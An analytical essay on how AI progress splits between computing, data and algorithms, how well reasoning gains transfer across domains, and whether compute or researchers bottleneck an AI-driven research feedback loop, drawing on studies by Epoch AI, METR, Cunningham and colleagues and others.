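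Some results suggest that the second possibility is common. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which reinforcement learning improved mathematics scores even though the rewards were random or wrong. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat prompts, with another model grading the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. A model can't learn much new mathematics from chat, so most of the ability was probably there already. Skill at open-ended writing was harder to bring out. It improved only with a grading model, and it improved more when the prompts were also open-ended.

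Transfer looks better than it is when pretraining has already covered the test domain. The local gains on logic puzzles are therefore more informative than the wide gains on science, because pretraining is less likely to have covered the puzzles. Cheng and colleagues generated new Zebra puzzles for their test, which rules out memorised answers, but explanations of how to solve this type of puzzle have been on the web for decades.

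Fully open models such as Olmo 3 allow a better check, because anyone can search their training data for the test material. A team could also pretrain two small models, one on everything and one on everything except a chosen domain, then give both the same later training. Only the second model could be used to test whether skills transfer to an unseen domain. But removing a domain completely would be difficult, because text about chess, for example, also appears in novels and news reports.

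### How far away is a new domain?

The studies use "out of domain" or "out of distribution" for very different changes. A king in a card game may count as 13 instead of 10, or a model trained on mathematics may be tested on logic. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) gives a formal definition for agents, but it requires only that the training and test environments differ, without specifying by how much. *RLVE* randomly selected its 50 test environments from the same set of 400 as its training environments, so many of them probably closely resembled environments used in training.

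Comparing the words in two sets of problems can misjudge the distance between them in both directions. When Cheng and colleagues used this method to look for duplicates, it flagged distinct problems that shared a template. It could also make similar problems look distant. Packing boxes into a lorry and fitting talks into a conference programme share few words, but both can be solved by trying arrangements and backing out of bad ones. Measuring distance by how well skills transfer would avoid these errors, but it would make "skills transfer badly to distant domains" true by definition.

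Without an agreed measure, the conclusion can depend on which tests a team chooses. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, the fine-tuned model's average rose from 30.2 to 45.3 on science, programming, planning and healthcare exams, but fell from 45.7 to 21.1 on tests of conversation, common sense, instructions and made-up answers. A team would have reported successful transfer if it had run only the first four tests, and severe damage if it had run only the last four.

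Even the first result, that fine-tuning transferred well, depends on a single test of planning. Without that test, fine-tuning raises the model's average only from 36.6 to 37.5, while the average after reinforcement learning is 46.2.

Large jumps of this kind may also come from learning how to present an answer. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, the untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%. One fine-tuned version scored 1.1%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably giving answers that the scorer can't read. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%. This test and two others on which the untrained model started low account for about 8 of the 10 points of average improvement outside mathematics. Some of that improvement probably comes from better reasoning, but the scores don't measure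 how much.

Huan and colleagues tried to make transfer comparable across models with an index that divides a model's relative gain in other domains by its relative gain in mathematics. Another of their fine-tuned models, trained on solutions without long reasoning, improved its mathematics average only from 27.7 to 32.3. This small gain was the main reason its index for other reasoning was as high as 742. The model trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 80, although it did better on three of the four tests.

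## How much of past progress came from computing, data and algorithms?

The contributions of computing, data and algorithms to past progress are hard to separate, so they are an uncertain guide to which shortage would do the most damage. Training compute is fairly easy to track when developers publish enough detail. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the progress that extra computing doesn't explain. Most of their central estimates are that it grows by a factor of 2 to 10 a year. Some of that growth probably came from better data, and some might not have happened without more computing.

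### Matching an old model with less computing

The simplest way to measure progress in algorithms is to pick an old model and see how much less computing a newer method needs to match it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt well-known open models and compared them with AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computing, so efficiency had improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

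In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest using OpenAI's GPT-2 as the benchmark for language models. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Comparing only two models can give a misleading estimate of progress. For example, comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 would imply more than a sixfold gain in about six months. But GPT-5 can use extra compute to reason before it answers, and GPT-4.5 may have used its training compute unusually inefficiently.

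### Fitting a trend to hundreds of models

Ho and colleagues used 231 language models instead of a pair. They collected results on how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from Penn Treebank, another standard test collection. They then added the publication date to the scaling law:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference date. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how fast each penalty shrinks over time when the numbers of parameters and tokens stay the same. The team mostly left out the floor $E$ because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data.

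If $\beta$ is 0.37, close to the corrected value, doubling the dataset cuts the data penalty by about 23%. If models that are a year newer have a 23% lower data penalty on the same number of tokens, the newer methods have the same effect as doubling the data. If each year's methods also have the same effect as using 1.4 times as many parameters, compute efficiency grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

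In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 6.3 down to 1.8. Of about 90 versions tried, the ten best together give a factor of 2.9 a year, with an even wider interval. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, although nothing in the dataset directly shows a gain that large.

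Newer models have tended to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of date and size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias might shrink the estimated gain about tenfold. Efficiency would still have slightly more than doubled each year.

### Using benchmark scores instead of loss

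Estimates of progress based on pretraining loss miss much of the recent improvement. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining. Benchmark scores can capture these gains, but each benchmark becomes too easy within a few years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The team then assumed that

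$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b$$

where $C$ is training compute, $k$ measures how much computing helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms. Estimating $k$ requires models that differ only in computing. The team used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe.

The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year. A simplified version of the calculation, with training compute growing fivefold a year, shows how much depends on $k$:

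| Family used for $k$ | $k$ | Gain from computing | Remaining gain | Implied growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 3 times |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 4 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 20 times |

If $k$ is small, computing explains less of the improvement and more computing would be needed to produce the rest, so the implied efficiency gain rises steeply as $k$ falls. The team's full calculation gives gains of 4, 5 and 20 times a year for the three families, and 6 times with the average $k$. The team doubted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so the overall range is 1 to 50 times a year. Following the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

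Cunningham and colleagues cite two further estimates for the whole training process, including the stages after pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put the growth at 3.5 times a year in 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts it at 10 times a year. Epoch AI adds that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

### Splitting the growth

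Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so its logarithm is a sum, and each factor's share of the logarithmic growth can be calculated. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and computing's share is $\ln 5 / \ln 15$, or 59%. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, computing's share is $\ln 5 / \ln 50$, or 41%.

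| Estimate | Scope | Efficiency growth per year | Range | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 59% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, without better data | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of models up to 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 47% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole process | 3.5 times | not cited | 56% |
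| Epoch AI | Whole process | 10 times | not cited | 41% |

Every row assumes fivefold growth in compute, although growth was closer to fourfold in the earlier period. The estimates don't show whether computing or algorithms contributed more. In the third row, the range of 1 to 50 means computing's share could be anywhere from 29% to 100%.

The logarithmic split doesn't separate the amount of data from the rest of training compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) separated them by dividing up the improvement in text prediction itself. They used Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over every possible order of introducing the changes. Between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, more parameters account for 49% of the improvement, more training tokens for 32%, and greater efficiency for 19%. This is the closest published answer to how much computing, data and algorithms each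 contributed, but the 32% covers only the amount of data, not its quality.

These shares don't show which input is the bottleneck. If a bicycle workshop goes from 10 frames and 20 wheels to 50 frames and 100 wheels, it can make five times as many bicycles. Both inputs grew fivefold, so this kind of accounting gives each half the credit. But if only one input had grown, output would have stayed at 10 bicycles. A 59% share for computing likewise means only that computing grew faster than efficiency. METR's finding on training compute at Anthropic was also only about growth rates.

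Multiplying compute by efficiency also assumes that better algorithms are worth as much to a developer with few chips as to one with many. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which algorithms beyond a certain quality are useless until computing catches up. With $A$ for algorithms and $T$ for training compute, the two formulas compare as follows:

| $T$ | $A$ | $A \times T$ | $\min(A,T) \times T$ |
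|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

As long as algorithms and computing grow together, both formulas produce the same history. They differ only in the last row, where computing stays fixed. A record of models trained while algorithms and computing were both growing is little help with that case, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

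### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments by rebuilding old methods and training them again. They first undid the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time, including changes to how the network tracks word order and how it adjusts its weights. Most of the changes had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Together, the improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7, so combining the gains that individual papers report can exaggerate progress.

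The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. Both improved with more computing, but the transformers improved faster:

$$L - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.093} \text{ (transformer)}, \qquad L - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.067} \text{ (LSTM)}$$

The 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss. Given these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's computing multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold at the weakest performance level compared and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolation puts it at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. A transformer with 2017-style components had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so the later refinements seem to help about equally at every scale.

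A better balance between parameters and tokens also matters more in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that replacing the earlier rule, which favoured larger models, with Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. They used the faulty constants from the original scaling law, and the corrected ones give about 2.4. Their estimate of total progress wouldn't change, because the share attributed to the transformer would rise to compensate.

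Algorithmic efficiency rose by an estimated 3,360 times in total between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency might have risen only about 20 times over those years, compared with the 32 times that Moore's law delivers in a decade.

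Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. The lower figure is consistent with the paper's total of 76 times for small models, which includes rough allowances for better data and a better way of splitting text into tokens. Adding the same allowances at large scale would raise the figure of 2.1 to about 2.4.

The direction of this result seems more reliable than its size. The figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, and the 2023 scale in the paper is about 60,000 times that. If the true gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total falls to 485 or rises to about 36,000. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning to scale transformers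 and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs.

If this is right, measured efficiency can keep growing without new inventions. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year just because they get bigger, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of two. This might explain why the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared.

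A developer with a fixed supply of chips would then have missed much of the algorithmic progress of the past decade. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they had more computing every year. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as some university laboratories already do, and they might find gains that were missed while computing was growing.

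### Better data counted as better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text. Most other estimates compare models with different training data, so better data counts as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that this makes "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the progress that computing doesn't explain.

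The problem affects a common argument for optimism about data. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that models had become more efficient mainly in their use of data. In the comparison with GPT-3, greater data efficiency accounts for 17% of the improvement and greater parameter efficiency for only 2%. Cunningham and colleagues note that this seems to imply that models need less and less data and won't run short of it. But a cleaner corpus would produce the same statistic as a better learning method, and the 2024 study can't separate the two. If most of the gain came from cleaner text, it depended on having a large web to select from, and it will be harder to repeat once developers have picked out the best pages.

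An experiment can separate the two by training old and new model recipes on both old and new data. Suppose reaching a certain score takes this much computing (the numbers are invented):

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 100 | 20 |
| 2025 recipe | 50 | 10 |

The new data saves a factor of five with either recipe, and the new recipe saves a factor of two with either dataset. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for 70% of the tenfold gain.

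*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares real recipes and datasets. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute. They differ in the optimiser, the activation functions and other parts of the design. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest ones, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on the whole web and use a classifier to predict which text will improve a model. Data contributed more than the recipes did, but Patel and Han call it "naive" to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

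One reason for caution is that Patel and Han ran relatively small experiments and studied only pretraining. Small experiments would understate any improvement that helps mainly in large runs. Their comparison also begins in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The transformer may have been the main advance of the 2010s, and better data may have contributed more than further changes to the model after that.

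Gundlach and colleagues cite the DataComp-LM project's claim that its corpus made training 10 times as efficient. Most older web datasets in that project were within a factor of 3 of each other. Even a tenfold gain from better data is small next to a factor of 3,360, but it would be a large part of the progress since 2019.

In the same essay, Millidge describes 2022 to 2024 as a period when developers largely scaled up models and data. He sees signs that algorithmic progress has contributed more since then, such as a more efficient attention mechanism from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a new optimiser called Muon. He counts the success of reinforcement learning partly as a data breakthrough, because models had to become good enough at ordinary prediction to solve some of the tasks before they could learn from being scored on them.

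How much this matters for the future depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text probably gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep producing more data for the later training stages, perhaps with help from AI. If so, past gains from filtering would be a poor guide to how long progress can continue, but a shortage of web text wouldn't end all progress from better data.

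Gains from better data can also depend on computing that most estimates leave out. These estimates count only the final training run, but generating synthetic data takes computing too, a good deal of it in the case of Olmo 3. If the data makes the next model better, the improvement looks like algorithmic progress even though it came from additional computing. For a similar reason, Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models trained to imitate a larger model, but they couldn't remove this effect from closed models whose developers don't publish how they made their data.

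### What benchmark gains leave out

All of these estimates measure the computing needed to reach a certain test score, and a model that reaches that score may not do as well on other work. Qwen 2.5 did much better than Olmo 3 on the held-back test, but an efficiency estimate based only on the programming test the Olmo team monitored would have shown the two models as equally capable.

Suppose a year of new methods cuts the computing needed to reach a given level of performance to a tenth on familiar benchmarks, but only to a third on unfamiliar work. If training compute also grows fivefold, computing accounts for 41% of progress on the benchmarks and 59% on the unfamiliar work. Benchmarks can therefore overstate the importance of algorithms for general AI, relative to computing, when algorithmic gains transfer poorly to unfamiliar work.

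Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 38 benchmarks in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and a single capability number hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their number predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did roughly the opposite. A developer who concentrates on skills that many benchmarks test will appear to have more efficient algorithms than one who improves less-tested skills.

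Estimates can also understate algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some innovations make training more stable or models more useful without reducing the computing needed to reach a given loss. Methods that improve learning in unfamiliar settings could be similarly undervalued if the benchmarks contain few such settings.

Cunningham and colleagues' model separates the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Better algorithms could raise the narrow capabilities much faster than the broad ones, for example if there is too little data on broad skills. Efficiency measured on programming and mathematics would then be a fairly good guide to how fast AI can improve its own software, but a much weaker guide to how soon it can do most other jobs.

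## Does finding better algorithms need more computing or more researchers?

Improving an algorithm takes researchers to think of changes and chips to test them, usually by training models with them. If researchers are the bottleneck, AI systems that can do their work could greatly speed up progress without any new data centres. If chips are the bottleneck, the same systems would help much less, because there would be too few chips to test their ideas.

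### Where research computing goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that, or 10%, was spent on final training runs. Epoch AI counts a run as final if it produced the version of a model that OpenAI released. The estimate covers models released between April 2024 and March 2025, including GPT-4.5.

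The other 90% covers more than experiments. It includes runs that show how a method behaves as models grow and "derisking runs" that prepare for a large run, but also the generation of synthetic data, which is closer to production than to research. It would also include the training of any large model that OpenAI never released.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Denain and Wu found similar ratios at Chinese companies in 2026, and that *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* gives similar ones for the Olmo 3 models. Cunningham and colleagues describe experimental compute as training that doesn't directly affect the weights in a public product. Read literally, this definition is narrower than the one behind Epoch AI's 90% figure. It would exclude the 4.9 million chip-hours used to generate Olmo 3's synthetic data, because generating text isn't training.

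If most of the cost is exploration, a company that learns from the leaders what works could reproduce their results for far less money. But Epoch AI notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Followers probably still have to find out which of the leaders' changes matter and how to make them work in their own models.

None of this means that computing for experiments is a strict bottleneck, since OpenAI might have made as much progress in 2024 with half the chips and twice the researchers.

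### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$Y$ is research output, $K$ is experimental computing and $L$ is research labour, each relative to its present level. The weight $a$ measures how much computing matters at present. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is near zero for the bicycle workshop and very large for the house with two sources of heat.

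Suppose a laboratory gets ten times the research labour and no more computing, and $a$ is 0.5. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1, and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times its old level. If $\sigma$ is 2, then $\rho$ is 0.5, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times. At $\sigma$ = 1 the formula turns into the product $K^{0.5}L^{0.5}$, which gives 3.2 times. The differences are much larger for bigger increases in labour:

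| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.00 times | 32 times | 266 times |

The last row is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, one leading developer's current computing could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, however, adding researchers can at most double output. Running the AI researchers also takes chips. If they took half the chips the laboratory uses for experiments, output would not rise at all at $\sigma$ = 0.5, but would rise about 260-fold at $\sigma$ = 2.

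The weight $a$ matters too. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, $a$ equals computing's share of what it spends on the two inputs. Parker Whitfill, an economist, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which makes computing's share 59%. Counting everything in Epoch AI's estimate except the final runs, or $4.5 billion, raises it to 87%. Ten times the research labour then has these effects:

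| Computing's share | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 59% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |
| 87% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

So the definition of an experiment, which looks like a matter of bookkeeping, changes the answer about as much as $\sigma$ does.

### One set of records, two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When labour becomes more expensive relative to computing, a company should use more computing per employee, and $\sigma$ determines how much more:

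$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here $w$ is the average wage and $r$ is the price of computing. The price of computing fell steeply, and computing per employee rose even more steeply. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, chips and researchers would be good substitutes, since a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing goes with about six times as much computing per employee.

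The second version of the estimate counts experiments instead of raw computing. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research computing by training computing to get the number of experiments a company could run at close to full size. They estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the value for frames and wheels.

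A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose that over several years wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and both computing per researcher and the size of the largest training run grow 100-fold. In the first version, a tenfold change in relative prices has led to a 100-fold change in proportions, so $\sigma$ is 2. In the second, a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much (100 times the computing at a tenth of the price), but the laboratory still runs as many per researcher as before. The proportions have not changed despite the higher price, so $\sigma$ is 0.

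The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts include staff outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. The weakest figure is the one for research computing, which Whitfill and Wu set at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown implies that research computing was nine times as large as the computing used for final training runs. The two estimates probably differ because the report counted many trial runs as training.

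Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't affect either estimate of $\sigma$. But assuming the ratio never changed means assuming every company could always run the same number of full-size experiments, which is one of the quantities the second version is about. Whitfill and Wu say the second version's estimate could be badly wrong. On the other hand, if the first version were right, adding training computing to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

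The choice matters because a low $\sigma$ caps research effort when the supply of chips is fixed. A runaway acceleration would then be possible only if each advance made the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have set off the acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. They consider a runaway acceleration plausible if $\sigma$ is above 1.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. This answers the first version of the argument but not the second. If a new method makes every training run four times as efficient, the laboratory can train a better model on the same chips, but a full-size test of the next idea still takes as many chips as before.

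Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. In some cases researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, as the Olmo team did when it chose its data mix. But some gains, including much of the transformer's, show up only at large scale. Research can also improve extrapolation. If AI systems worked out how to get the same information from runs a tenth as large, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. A single improvement like this wouldn't remove the ceiling, but a continuing series might.

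A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, still called these findings inconclusive and offered no new estimate. They suggested that a laboratory could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

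Without direct evidence, people rely on analogies. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that inputs in other parts of the economy are often hard to substitute for one another, so we should expect some of the same in AI research. The example is a study of manufacturing, which seems a weak guide to AI. Whitfill adds that $\sigma$ may change over time. If it started above 1 and fell below 1 as AI labour became plentiful, progress would accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

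### The loop from better AI to better algorithms

The model by Cunningham and colleagues has two stages. In the first, human researchers, AI systems and experimental computing produce better algorithms. In the second, those algorithms combine with training computing and data to produce a more capable AI system, which then helps with the first stage. A shortage of researchers or experimental computing slows the discovery of algorithms, while a shortage of data reduces how much each discovery improves the AI system. Either could weaken this feedback loop, but data affects research only through the quality of the AI systems that take part in it.

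Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff or computing. The answer depends on three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per point} \times \text{points per unit of efficiency} > 1$$

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the index. The index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), so one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency (1/6.5). Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1.

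A return of 1 means that research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep the same rate of improvement, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Suppose new algorithms make training 15% more efficient. Continuing at the same pace now takes 15% more research effort, but the AI system is also one point better. Progress speeds up if the better system raises research productivity by more than 15%, and slows down if the gain is smaller, unless the company hires more people or buys more chips.

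The observed gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per point, compounded. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to argue that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point. Productivity at individual tasks also overstates the effect on research as a whole, since research depends on more than labour.

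The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain, because it rests on one estimate of how fast algorithms improve. The other estimates of efficiency growth change it a good deal, even if research effort still triples each year:

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
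| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With Epoch AI's estimate, even the present 9% would be enough. Chan and colleagues cite separate estimates for three subfields of AI, in which the return to research ranges from 1.2 to 1.9. The threshold would then range from 13% down to 8%. But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold in a year while efficiency tripled, the return would be 0.5 and the threshold 31%.

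Spending provides a rougher check. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain per point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems, multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a gain of 15% would require spending about half the budget on running AI systems. No laboratory publishes this share.

### After METR's study

The calibration dates from September 2026, before METR published its findings on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling passes the 15% threshold only if the newer model is fewer than five points ahead.

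It was probably further ahead than that. The best models gain about 14 points a year by Epoch AI's measure. At twice that pace, they would gain about nine points in four months, and a doubling over nine points is an increase of 8% per point. So the calibration stays roughly the same even if the 12-fold figure is taken at face value.

METR's main result, that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, doesn't directly test the condition, which concerns a company whose staff and computing have stopped growing. Anthropic's computing was still growing. The result does make the 9% seem less likely to be fixed, because AI's contribution grew during the period METR studied. Cunningham and colleagues also expected the gain per point to keep rising.

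METR found no significant bottleneck, which suggests that a shortage of computing for experiments wasn't close to stopping progress at Anthropic. But according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether it had plenty of chips or its researchers had found ways to manage with fewer.

### When the extra researchers are AI systems

The formula counts an AI system as a number of extra researchers, as if it could do everything they do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model that separates efficiency, which lets a system do more work on each chip, from capability, which lets it take over tasks that only people could do before. Because the tasks complement each other, doing more of the automated ones helps less and less while people still have to do the rest. Human labour could then be the bottleneck even with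 unlimited AI labour. The model deliberately leaves out experimental computing, so it can't show whether that or human labour would run short first.

OpenAI's records suggest that people still do a lot of the work that AI systems can't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

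The agents contribute even less to the choice of ideas. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those working on safety and later training stages credited people with all the main ideas. Pretraining researchers had developed some solutions jointly with the agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention but wasn't at all sure this would last.

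An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, gives some idea of what happens when a laboratory simply buys more AI labour. An agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People working on the same problem still find improvements, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed.

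The agent's budget covered both the chips for experiments and the cost of running the agent, so more money would have bought more of both. That suggests the agent ran short of good ideas rather than computing. However, the curve comes from a single run, and NanoGPT is so small that experiments on it need little computing. Research on full-size models might run short of chips much earlier.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

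OpenAI also asked 101 research staff how much of their team's computing they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of computing and 40% of headcount. The staff seem to value computing slightly more than colleagues, since they would give up a smaller share of it.

The answers also give a rough estimate of the weight $a$. If losing 30% of the computing hurts as much as losing 40% of the people, and $\sigma$ is 1, then $0.7^a$ must equal $0.6^{1-a}$, so $a$ is about 0.59. Computing also made up 59% of OpenAI's spending on salaries and research computing in 2024. The match is probably luck, but both figures suggest that neither input matters far more than the other.

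A team that made either sacrifice would keep 81% of its output, so the agents must raise the team's output by about 23% for the trade to be worth making. Using 0.5 or 2 for $\sigma$ changes this only to 26% or 22%. The required gain is far smaller than the fourfold and twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported, although the two companies asked very different questions. The OpenAI figures are also guesses, since few of the staff are likely to have tried working with 30% less computing.

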